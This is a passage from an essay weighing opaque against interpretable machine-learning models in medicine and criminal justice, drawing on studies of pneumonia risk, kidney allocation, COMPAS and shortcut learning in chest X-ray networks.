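Some advocates of medical AI think it is unreasonable to require a randomised trial for every program. David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, made this case alongside Hinton in the university's *A recipe to save lives*. He says the belief that everything needs a randomised trial could slow adoption. In his view, most of these programs are diagnostic tests or predictive scores, which can't reasonably be tested that way, though hospitals must still validate them and assess their impact.

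Naylor is right that a diagnosis can be checked without a randomised trial. If a program calls a mole cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is. But the biopsy doesn't show whether using the program benefits patients. Doctors are justified in prescribing lithium without knowing how it works because trials have shown that it helps patients. If nobody has run such a trial on a model, the comparison with lithium gives no reason to ignore how the model works. These trials are often possible. For example, a hospital could turn on a sepsis alarm in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in the other wards. A court would find it much harder to release defendants at random to test a model that predicts reoffending, so London's medical argument gives weaker support to opaque models in criminal justice.

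### Chan's reply on lithium

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, the philosopher Berman Chan (2023) thinks doctors should usually avoid opaque models, even reliable ones. He argues that a doctor can't treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless she can explain her diagnoses and recommendations. A patient who receives terrible news without reasons may refuse to believe it, and so refuse treatment. Someone choosing between treatments needs to know why the doctor favours one. A patient on chemotherapy may give up when the side effects start if the doctor can't say why it is worth continuing. Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to stick to a treatment if their doctor answers all their questions.

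He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque model as a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can then confirm its suggestion from her own knowledge. She may also use one for a consenting patient whose outlook is so poor that there is little to lose.

Chan considers London's point about lithium the best objection to his view. He replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she does know why she is prescribing it. Her patient has unstable moods, trials have included people of the patient's age and sex, and she can look up how many of them improved. With an opaque model, she might know the estimated chance of success but not which facts about her patient strongly influenced the recommendation.

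This difference is real, but it seems smaller than Chan suggests. If researchers have tested a model properly, the doctor can also look up what kinds of patients took part and how many of them benefited. But she doesn't know the rule that matches this patient to this treatment. She would need it most if a fact in the record turned out to be wrong. Suppose she learns that an overactive thyroid is causing her patient's mood swings. If she chose lithium herself, she knows at once that her reason for choosing it no longer holds. If an opaque model recommended it, she can correct the record and run the model again, but that helps only if the model takes thyroid disease into account, and she may not know whether it does.

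Chan's argument is stronger when a model recommends a drug that nobody has tested for the patient's condition. He points out that much of the appeal of these models is that they can find such treatments by drawing on far more data than a doctor could search. But the doctor would find only trials of the drug for other illnesses, so she couldn't defend prescribing it as she would defend prescribing lithium. London's conditions would also prevent her from relying on the model until a trial had tested its recommendations, so he and Chan disagree less about these cases than it first appears.

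They disagree about models that have passed such a trial. Chan thinks a doctor may keep to her own judgment if she can't confirm the model's advice and still disagrees with it. His spellchecker exception therefore saves patients only if their doctors recognise a mistake once the model points it out. It could leave out many patients. Chan cites an estimate by the US National Academies that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10 per cent of patient deaths.

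A trial would already measure some of the benefits Chan attributes to explanation. If patients abandon a treatment because nobody can tell them why they need it, fewer will recover, and the opaque model will do worse in the trial. Those losses bear on premise 2, which concerns which option leads to the fewest serious errors. A trial that counts deaths and recoveries won't measure a loss of dignity, so that loss has to be weighed under premise 4.

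### Whether human experts are opaque too

Defenders of opaque models often point out that doctors and judges can't fully explain themselves either. Hinton illustrated this for the University of Toronto by writing a "2" on a piece of paper and asking what made it a 2. He said people will name some features if pressed, but he can draw other 2s that have none of them. He thinks radiologists read scans in much the same way.

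*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) develops this into an argument about regulation. It argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. In 2018, for instance, a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. No judge could meet that standard, because she can say how much weight she gave to a defendant's record but not how her brain arrived at that weight. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds, depending on whether he likes the applicant, and find respectable reasons afterwards.

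Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people can easily be wrong about their own reasons. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

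Even so, the argument from human opacity doesn't show that a model can do without reasons. Zerilli and his co-authors support a legal right to an explanation. They want models to give the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted for or against someone and what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a customer that he would have qualified for its cheapest rate if he had done no more than a tenth of his driving at night. Judges and loan officers routinely give reasons of this sort, so an opaque model that can't give them falls below the human standard.

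A neural network's decisions may not be explainable in terms people understand. A network that recognises dogs, for example, may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. A post hoc explanation could translate the combination into familiar terms, but nobody could be sure the translation was faithful.

Human reasons may also be unfaithful, but giving them can change a person's later decisions. When experimenters later showed the choice-blindness participants the same pairs of faces, those who had received the wrong photograph tended to choose the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. Giving a reason seems to have changed their later choice. Similarly, if a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues can challenge her, and she may change how she decides.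 A model's post hoc explanation has no such effect, because its next output will depend on its weights and inputs, whatever the last explanation was.

Another argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that people design them, are responsible for what they build, and can change it, whereas nobody can redesign a pilot's brain. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. One of the main causes was an automatic control system that relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design depended on one sensor, so that they could change it. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have helped them.

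This is a good reason to make machines as transparent as is reasonably possible. But it doesn't establish how many lives it is reasonable to lose for transparency, which is the subject of premise 4. The crash is also an imperfect guide to opaque models, because the fault was an ordinary design decision that engineers could find and understand. Engineers inspecting a neural network may find only millions of numbers, though they can still check which sensors feed it and test what happens when one fails.

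Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that machines should meet a stricter standard than people even if both are equally transparent. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, he argues, so their hidden processes are stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no human would make. His extreme example is some AI theorists' fear that a machine might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary example is that a model might find new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it.

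Hill may exaggerate how uniform people are. Hinton complains that radiologists measure the same irregular tumour differently, which makes its growth hard to track between scans, whereas a program would at least be consistent. But Hill is right that familiar mistakes are easier to guard against. Hospitals have had much longer to learn how tired doctors go wrong than how a new model does, and they have second opinions and checklists to catch some of the doctors' errors.

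Validation can miss such failures if they are rare. Suppose a model makes no catastrophic mistakes in 3,000 test cases. At 95% confidence, its true rate of catastrophic mistakes could still be as high as one in 1,000. If hospitals used it on a million patients, it could make 1,000 such mistakes. Under Premise 1, decision-makers must count these mistakes too, even though none appeared in the test. Experts may be able to spot a dangerous rule in an interpretable model before it harms anyone, in which case understanding the model would itself save lives.

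## Whether an understandable model has to be less accurate

The case for putting accuracy first depends on the opaque model being more accurate. Many people assume it is, because an opaque model can use any pattern in the data, while an interpretable one can use only patterns that people can follow. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing it.

### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

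Limiting a model to a short list of rules can't improve the best possible fit to the training cases, because a developer who may use a list of any length can also choose a short one. But the model is needed to predict outcomes that aren't yet known, and on new cases the limit may not reduce accuracy and may even improve it.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, 26 of whom defaulted, and knows two facts about each of them:

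| Missed a payment | Credit card near its limit | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 16 |
| Yes | No | 6 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 3 |
| No | No | 68 | 4 |

A rule that predicts default for everyone who missed a payment gets 14 borrowers wrong: 4 in the top row, 3 in each of the middle rows and 4 in the bottom row. Suppose five people in the bottom row have house numbers ending in 7, and they happen to include all four who defaulted. If the developer adds a rule that predicts default for those five, the model makes only 11 errors. But if house numbers have nothing to do with repayment, the added rule will make predictions worse for the next 100 borrowers. It will flag about five people in the bottom row, nearly all of them reliable, and still miss most of the defaulters there. The longer model should then make about 18 errors, compared with about 14 for the shorter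 one.

Statisticians call this overfitting. Developers can limit it by testing each added rule on cases they held back from training, and data on thousands of borrowers would have made the coincidence far less likely. Complexity improves accuracy when the extra pattern is real. If a missed payment were a bad sign only for people under 30, a model that couldn't combine age with missed payments would do worse on new borrowers, and more data wouldn't fix that.

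### Many models that fit equally well

A simple model can also match a complicated one on the lender's records. The missed-payment rule makes 14 errors, and so does predicting default for everyone whose card is near its limit, for everyone with both warning signs, or for everyone with either. The four rules give different predictions for the 12 borrowers in the middle rows, but half of those borrowers defaulted, so the total number of errors is the same. No model, however complicated, can do better on these records using only these two facts.

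A Rashomon set is a collection of models that do about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The lender might define its set as every model that makes at most 15 errors. The four one-line rules belong to that set, and a neural network might too.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives an example with 10,000 simulated credit scores. The formula behind them adds points for a long credit history and subtracts points for credit inquiries, late payments and heavy use of available credit. Five kinds of opaque model all learned to predict the scores with low error, yet they seemed to weigh the facts differently. In the true formula, credit use moves a score slightly more than late payments do, by an average of 25 points against 24.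 A post hoc method applied to one of the networks put late payments ahead, by 25.4 to 22.6. (Some of the disagreement may come from the post hoc method itself.)

This Rashomon set certainly contains an interpretable model, because Li's formula fits on one line. Nobody knows the formula for who survives pneumonia, so a hospital can't assume that its own set contains an interpretable model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

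In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should expect to find an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box. She reasons that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them will often be interpretable. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. She has worked on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and says she has never found one that needed a fully opaque model.

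Rudin cites a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, as an example of uncritical belief in the myth that an understandable model has to be less accurate. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but its axes have no units, and Rudin points out that it wasn't based on any data.

One of her own projects was to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When her team ran different algorithms on the same version of the data, their performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by using the models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. An opaque model could also have learned from the corrected data, so this is mainly a reason to use interpretable models during development.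 But Rudin reports that the most accurate models her team found at the end were sparse, with few inputs.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

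The comparison counts against COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a long, secret questionnaire was no better than three rules, but not whether a neural network could beat both. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

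Long questionnaires also give people more chances to make mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. The three rules need only age, sex and number of past offences.

A program called CORELS found those rules by minimising the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it removes at least one percentage point of error. The lender's house-number rule removed three points, so CORELS would include it at that setting. A λ of 0.04 would exclude it but still include the missed-payment rule, which removes twelve. Checking every possible list could take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin admits that interpretable models generally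 take more computing and expertise to build, but she thinks the extra effort is justified when a flawed model could ruin someone's life.

Rudin's team at Duke tested her approach publicly in 2018, in the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities. The organisers asked teams to build an opaque model of loan repayment and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable model instead and, by its own account, lost almost no accuracy. The data were again a table of meaningful records, the kind for which her claim is strongest.

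### How large the gap is on tables of records

Opaque models often seem to have an advantage on such tables, though usually a small one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four kinds of opaque model on eight datasets where the task was to sort cases into two classes. The opaque models averaged an AUC of 0.917. An additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings, had 0.900, and a linear model, which allows only straight lines, had 0.883.

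Out of 1,000 random pairs with one case from each class, the opaque models would rank 917 correctly and the additive model 900, which is 17 fewer. A gap of this size would affect about 570 of the 33,775 pairs in the Emory sepsis table. A hospital can't use this gap to work out how many more patients it would miss, because that depends on where it sets the alarm.

The size of this gap is only a rough guide to medicine or credit. Three of the eight datasets were medical, and the others included spam emails and the quality of Portuguese wines. The 95 per cent interval around each figure is about 0.004 either way, but it covers only the variation from splitting the same datasets differently. Selbæk and Hammer say the variation between datasets is considerably larger. The gap might be bigger than this average if a developer picked the best opaque model for each task, or smaller if the developer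 kept correcting the data, as Rudin's team did in New York.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin, although they were mainly testing explanation methods. They turned post hoc explanations of the opaque models into predictors, and the best of these had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They argue that a hospital could therefore keep the opaque model's accuracy and get explanations that are nearly as informative as the additive model. But these explanations leave out how inputs combine, which Selbæk and Hammer think gave the opaque models their remaining advantage. A doctor who reads one learns roughly what she could have learned from an additive model, and very little about why the opaque model is more accurate.

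An additive model with 57 inputs, as in the spam dataset, isn't easy to follow either. People may also struggle with a short model if they don't know what its inputs mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to rate how well they understood the inputs in two datasets, one about telecoms customers and one about smokers. From the ten most useful inputs in each, they kept the five that the volunteers understood best, and report that accuracy stayed high. They compared these only with the five most useful inputs, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model would gain from using all the inputs.

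### Donor kidneys

An average gap in accuracy can hide the cases where it matters most. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney from a dead donor offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. Kidneys deteriorate during this process, and nearly 30 per cent of those recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. The organisation can place a kidney faster by skipping down the list, but this means passing over patients with a higher priority.

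In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a kidney would be accepted within 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the ordinary list, where it might go to waste, and 0.5 to skipping the list unnecessarily. If *p* is the chance of acceptance within 100 offers, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for keeping the kidney on the list and 0.5 × *p* for skipping it, so skipping is better when *p* is below two-thirds.

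The opaque model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers compared it with two sets of readable rules, one from a single decision tree and one of 80 rules selected from a large collection of trees. Each set made a decision only when its evidence put *p* clearly above or below two-thirds. If neither decided, or they contradicted each other, XGBoost made the decision. These were the results on 21,574 kidneys that the models had not seen in training:

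| | Kidneys | Average cost with XGBoost | Average cost with rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules agreed | 17,121 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the single tree decided | 1,689 | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the 80 rules decided | 1,371 | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Left to XGBoost | 1,393 | 0.202 | – | – |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

The percentages differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded costs. The 9.1 per cent increase also includes the kidneys that XGBoost decided on, where there could be no difference. For the kidneys that the rules decided on, the increase was about 10 per cent.

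Pollack and colleagues say the rules added essentially no error when both sets agreed. That is nearly true for any one kidney, but the sets agreed on so many that these kidneys account for about a third of the added error. The other two-thirds came from the 3,060 kidneys that only one set of rules decided. If the researchers had left those to XGBoost as well, readable rules would still have decided 79 per cent of cases, and overall error would have risen by only about 3 per cent.

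Compared with XGBoost, the rules left about 215 more hard-to-place kidneys on the ordinary list and unnecessarily skipped the list for about 70 more. We can't convert these counts into lives because the models predicted whether anyone would accept a kidney, not whether the transplant would work, and a kidney offered out of order may still be declined by everyone. The 0.5 also reflects a judgment about how much fairness to the people on the list matters, and a different value would change the gap between the rules and XGBoost.

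The study measured these losses in accuracy against people's past decisions, which may have been wrong. Because the 113 rules behind the decisions were readable, the researchers could ask an AI agent to compare them with medical research. The agent proposed reversing eight rules. Six involved donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys people had tended to refuse, although recent studies suggest these kidneys do not necessarily do worse after a transplant. Doctors still need to review the proposals. If the proposals are right, the study partly counted repeating old mistakes as accuracy, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than 9.1 per cent.

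### Images and free text

Unlike a column in a table, a single pixel in a photograph or scan means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels is unlikely to find a tumour. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote notes that the studies in which programs first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. He thinks a decision tree or regression is unlikely to work as well.

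Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains on images. She proposes building interpretability into the network, and in slides published by the Philadelphia Fed she says this can be done with no loss of accuracy. Grote describes two attempts. BagNets score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores, so people can see how much each patch contributed. They came close to the best networks on a standard test of everyday photographs. The other attempt, a mammogram network built by a group that included Rudin, compares parts of a scan with typical examples it has learned. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 at telling malignant growths from benign ones, and the network's was about seven points lower.

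Grote says the network comes close to the radiologists. That seems generous, since it would wrongly rank about 160 pairs in 1,000, compared with 90 for the radiologists. He also says it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so we can't tell from this example how much accuracy, if any, the network lost by being interpretable.

High scores on images can be misleading too. Grote cites a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Restricting the networks so that they couldn't use these cues would lower their accuracy on the original X-rays, but could raise it at a hospital that labels X-rays differently.

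Something similar can happen with free text. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) examines language models that use clinical notes to predict discharge from hospital. Some of their apparent accuracy came from words about discharge itself, which may enter the notes only once staff are already planning to send the patient home. When the researchers reduced the models' reliance on these words, AUC fell modestly in several settings, but the predicted probabilities became less overconfident and more accurate. Such words are of little use to a hospital that wants a forecast before anyone has decided on discharge. The study audited language models, though, so it doesn't show how well a simple model would do on the same notes.

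### Grote's doubts about simplicity

Grote favours interpretable models in medicine, but he thinks their supporters make the choice look too easy. Their case against the trade-off depends on how existing models have performed, so a new kind of opaque model could overturn it for any particular task. Rudin had never needed an opaque model for the problems she worked on up to 2018, but she could still need one for a later problem.

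Supporters can avoid some accuracy losses by counting hybrids such as the mammogram network as interpretable, but then it becomes unclear what "interpretable" means. The network uses a component in its last layers to highlight the regions it relied on. Grote asks whether building in this component makes the highlighting any more faithful than that of a post hoc method applied from outside. Comparing scans with typical examples may work only for diseases whose signs doctors already understand.

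If no interpretable model can match the best opaque one, Grote thinks the choice may depend on values. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals than one that does "miraculously well" in some conditions and fails badly in others. But hospitals can test how steadily each model performs. If the interpretable model makes fewer serious errors across the places that will use it, it is the more accurate model for that purpose. Hospitals have to choose between accuracy and understanding only if the opaque model still makes fewer serious errors in those tests.

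### Measuring the gap

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid opaque models whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model, and predicts that such models would then rarely qualify. The burden would be very heavy, because failing to find a good interpretable model, even after a year of searching, doesn't prove that none exists. Her weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so buyers could see the trade-off.

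AUC alone would not be enough for such a report. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.73 that overstates every risk by 15 percentage points. It argues that a model with an AUC of 0.71 and accurate probabilities would be more useful, since doctors and patients act on the stated risk. With the first model, a patient with a 10 per cent risk would hear that it was 25 per cent. But developers can often correct a consistent error like this without changing how the model ranks patients, so a hospital should try that before rejecting the model.

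A decision-maker should therefore start by testing both models, properly calibrated, on the same recent cases from the places that will use them. Suppose a hospital group does this with 2,000 patients. Only the opaque model is right about 60 of them, and only the interpretable model is right about 40. The opaque model is therefore right about 20 more patients, a lead of one percentage point. With so few disagreements, though, the 95 per cent interval for the true gap runs from about 0.02 to 1.98 points.

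The number of extra errors from a one-point gap in accuracy depends on how many people the model will affect. If the group uses it on 50,000 patients a year, the gap means 500 more errors, but the interval runs from about 10 to 990. Testing 20,000 patients, with the same rates of disagreement, would narrow the interval to roughly 345 to 655. A clinic that used the model on 200 patients a year would expect two more errors, and would need to know whether they were missed cancers or unnecessary phone calls.

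## When an implausible output is evidence of error

Testing on recent cases can show a hospital how often a model is wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. If premise 3 of the argument for accuracy is true, a doctor who finds a particular output absurd has no additional reason to think it is wrong, because once developers have validated a model, the plausibility of an output adds no information about whether it is right. The best-known counterexample to this premise is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

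### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

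*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced readable rules from the records of pneumonia patients. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive.

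The researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, though nobody found it inside them. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

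Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which describes 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has a curve for each of 46 inputs, plus terms for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods and 0.843 for logistic regression. If the old networks kept their lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, they would score roughly 0.86, so a hospital would lose little or no accuracy on these records by choosing the readable model.

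The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its other curves showed oddities that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. Risk seemed not to vary for heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but the records contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because staff had considered them normal and entered zero. Risk appeared to fall after the age of 100, probably because the dataset had so few patients that old. It also jumped at 67, which may be a real effect, since many people would have retired at about 65 and their activity and health insurance might have changed.

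All of these curves look strange, so the researchers had good reason to investigate each one. But they had to learn about the patients and the records to tell whether a pattern was dangerous, harmless, or real.

### Two readings of the same prediction

Caruana and colleagues describe the asthma pattern as something a model learns incorrectly. London, whose case for accuracy compared opaque models with lithium, thinks the prediction was correct for the question the records could answer. Some invented figures make the difference clearer:

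| Patients with pneumonia | Die under usual care | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 20% |
| With heart failure | 15% | 30% |
| All patients | 11% | 14% |

A model trained on hospital records learns the risks in the first column. If it gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk, it is right about what happens to them under usual care. London suggests that a hospital could use such a model to find patients who still often die under usual care and might benefit from more treatment. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the risks in the second column.

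Caruana seems to accept this. In the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before hospitals use it for admissions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual treatment.

Caruana and London disagree about how to prevent the mistake. Caruana thinks human experts must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. London thinks the hospital should work out which decision its records can support, validate the model for that decision, and use it only for that. Every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, so records like these are probably a poor guide to what would happen without treatment. A hospital can recognize this without looking inside the model. London adds that if the records included each patient's treatment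 in enough detail, even a simple program would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

The heart failure row supports London's argument. A model that gives these patients a 15 per cent risk understates the danger of sending them home by half, yet the figure will seem sensible because it is above average and heart failure is a serious illness. A reviewer would notice the treatment effect for asthma, because it reverses the expected order there, but would miss an equally large effect for heart failure, and correcting the asthma curve would not fix that error.

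What happened supports Caruana's view, though. Doctors presumably knew all along that they gave asthma patients extra care, yet according to the slides, people made the discovery because they could read the rules. London's procedure works if someone asks the right question about the records, and people asked it here because they saw an absurd rule.

Editing the model is also difficult. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But if hospitals nearly always admitted asthma patients, the records contain little evidence about how much to raise it, and a doctor would have to supply the figure. According to the slides, the suspicious input must also stay in the model during the repair. A likely reason is that other inputs can stand in for it. Wheezing is one of the 46 inputs, so a model trained without the asthma column might learn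 that wheezing is protective.

On London's reading, premise 3 holds only for a model that someone has validated for the decision at hand. A trial in which the model chose whom to send home could expose the asthma problem, but only after patients had died. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect unbiased data. A doctor who finds the rule absurd can report it before anyone is harmed.

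### Why a test set can miss the problem

Testing on held-out cases catches some false patterns. The lender's rule about house numbers would fail on new borrowers because the coincidence wouldn't happen again. But a test set of any size can't expose a misleading pattern that it shares with the training data. In the asthma example, the 4,352 test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so a model that rated asthma as protective scored better on both sets.

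Shortcut learning means relying on a signal that predicts the answer in the available data but has no stable connection to it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcut learning, mentions a case where the scanner's identity perfectly predicted which images were labeled as hip fractures.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health, a US government research centre. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network of hospitals.

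The likely explanation is that the network was partly detecting the hospital. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and its labels looser. Suppose someone picks at random one test image with pneumonia and one without. In about 73 of every 100 pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so anyone who knew only the hospital would rank them correctly. In about 25 pairs, both come from the same hospital, and a guess would be right half the time. That gives an AUC of roughly 0.86 from the hospital alone, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital is no help.

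A separate network could tell which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, getting 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same clues, so the researchers ran an experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two:

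| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on the internal test and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to make its predictions. A buyer who compared only the internal scores would choose the network in the last row, which did worst in Indiana.

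Hospitals can catch this kind of shortcut by testing the model on images from elsewhere, without judging plausibility. The images may need to come from some distance away. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on images from another source. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on those images also did well on internal tests and badly on external ones.

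Testing a network at other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to spot the tube instead of the collapse. It could then score well at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving at an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet. A doctor knows that the tube comes after the diagnosis. Because she didn't learn this by matching X-rays to labels, she can recognise an error that testing on more X-rays of the same kind wouldn't reveal.

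But first she has to know that the network is relying on the tube. If it reports a collapsed lung in a patient who has one, nothing about the output seems wrong. Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images themselves that emergency X-rays at Mount Sinai had inverted colours, which let a network identify the department every time. A post hoc explanation may not help. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, warns that in eye photographs a network can focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature there.

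Developers can also create cases in which the shortcut and the disease do not occur together. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a normal X-ray. When researchers gave the altered images to existing models, the models also raised their estimates for other diseases. Someone still has to judge which estimates should have stayed the same, but a doctor can do that without following the model's calculations.

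### Strange patterns that held up

A reviewer who rejected every strange prediction would have missed a discovery about knee pain. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4. In a US study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, Black patients reported much worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same X-ray grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points. Many researchers had concluded from results like this that the remaining gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

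In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays instead of copying the radiologists' grades. When they compared patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap in reported pain fell to 6.1 points. The network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the original gap, compared with 9 per cent for the radiologists' grades. The network seemed to have found physical signs of pain in knees that the standard scale rated as mild. Doctors had developed that scale decades earlier, using white British patients.

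A radiologist who saw little damage in one of these knees and overruled the network's prediction would have rejected an output that added new information. Her sense of what a painful knee looks like came partly from a scale that did not capture the signs the network had found.

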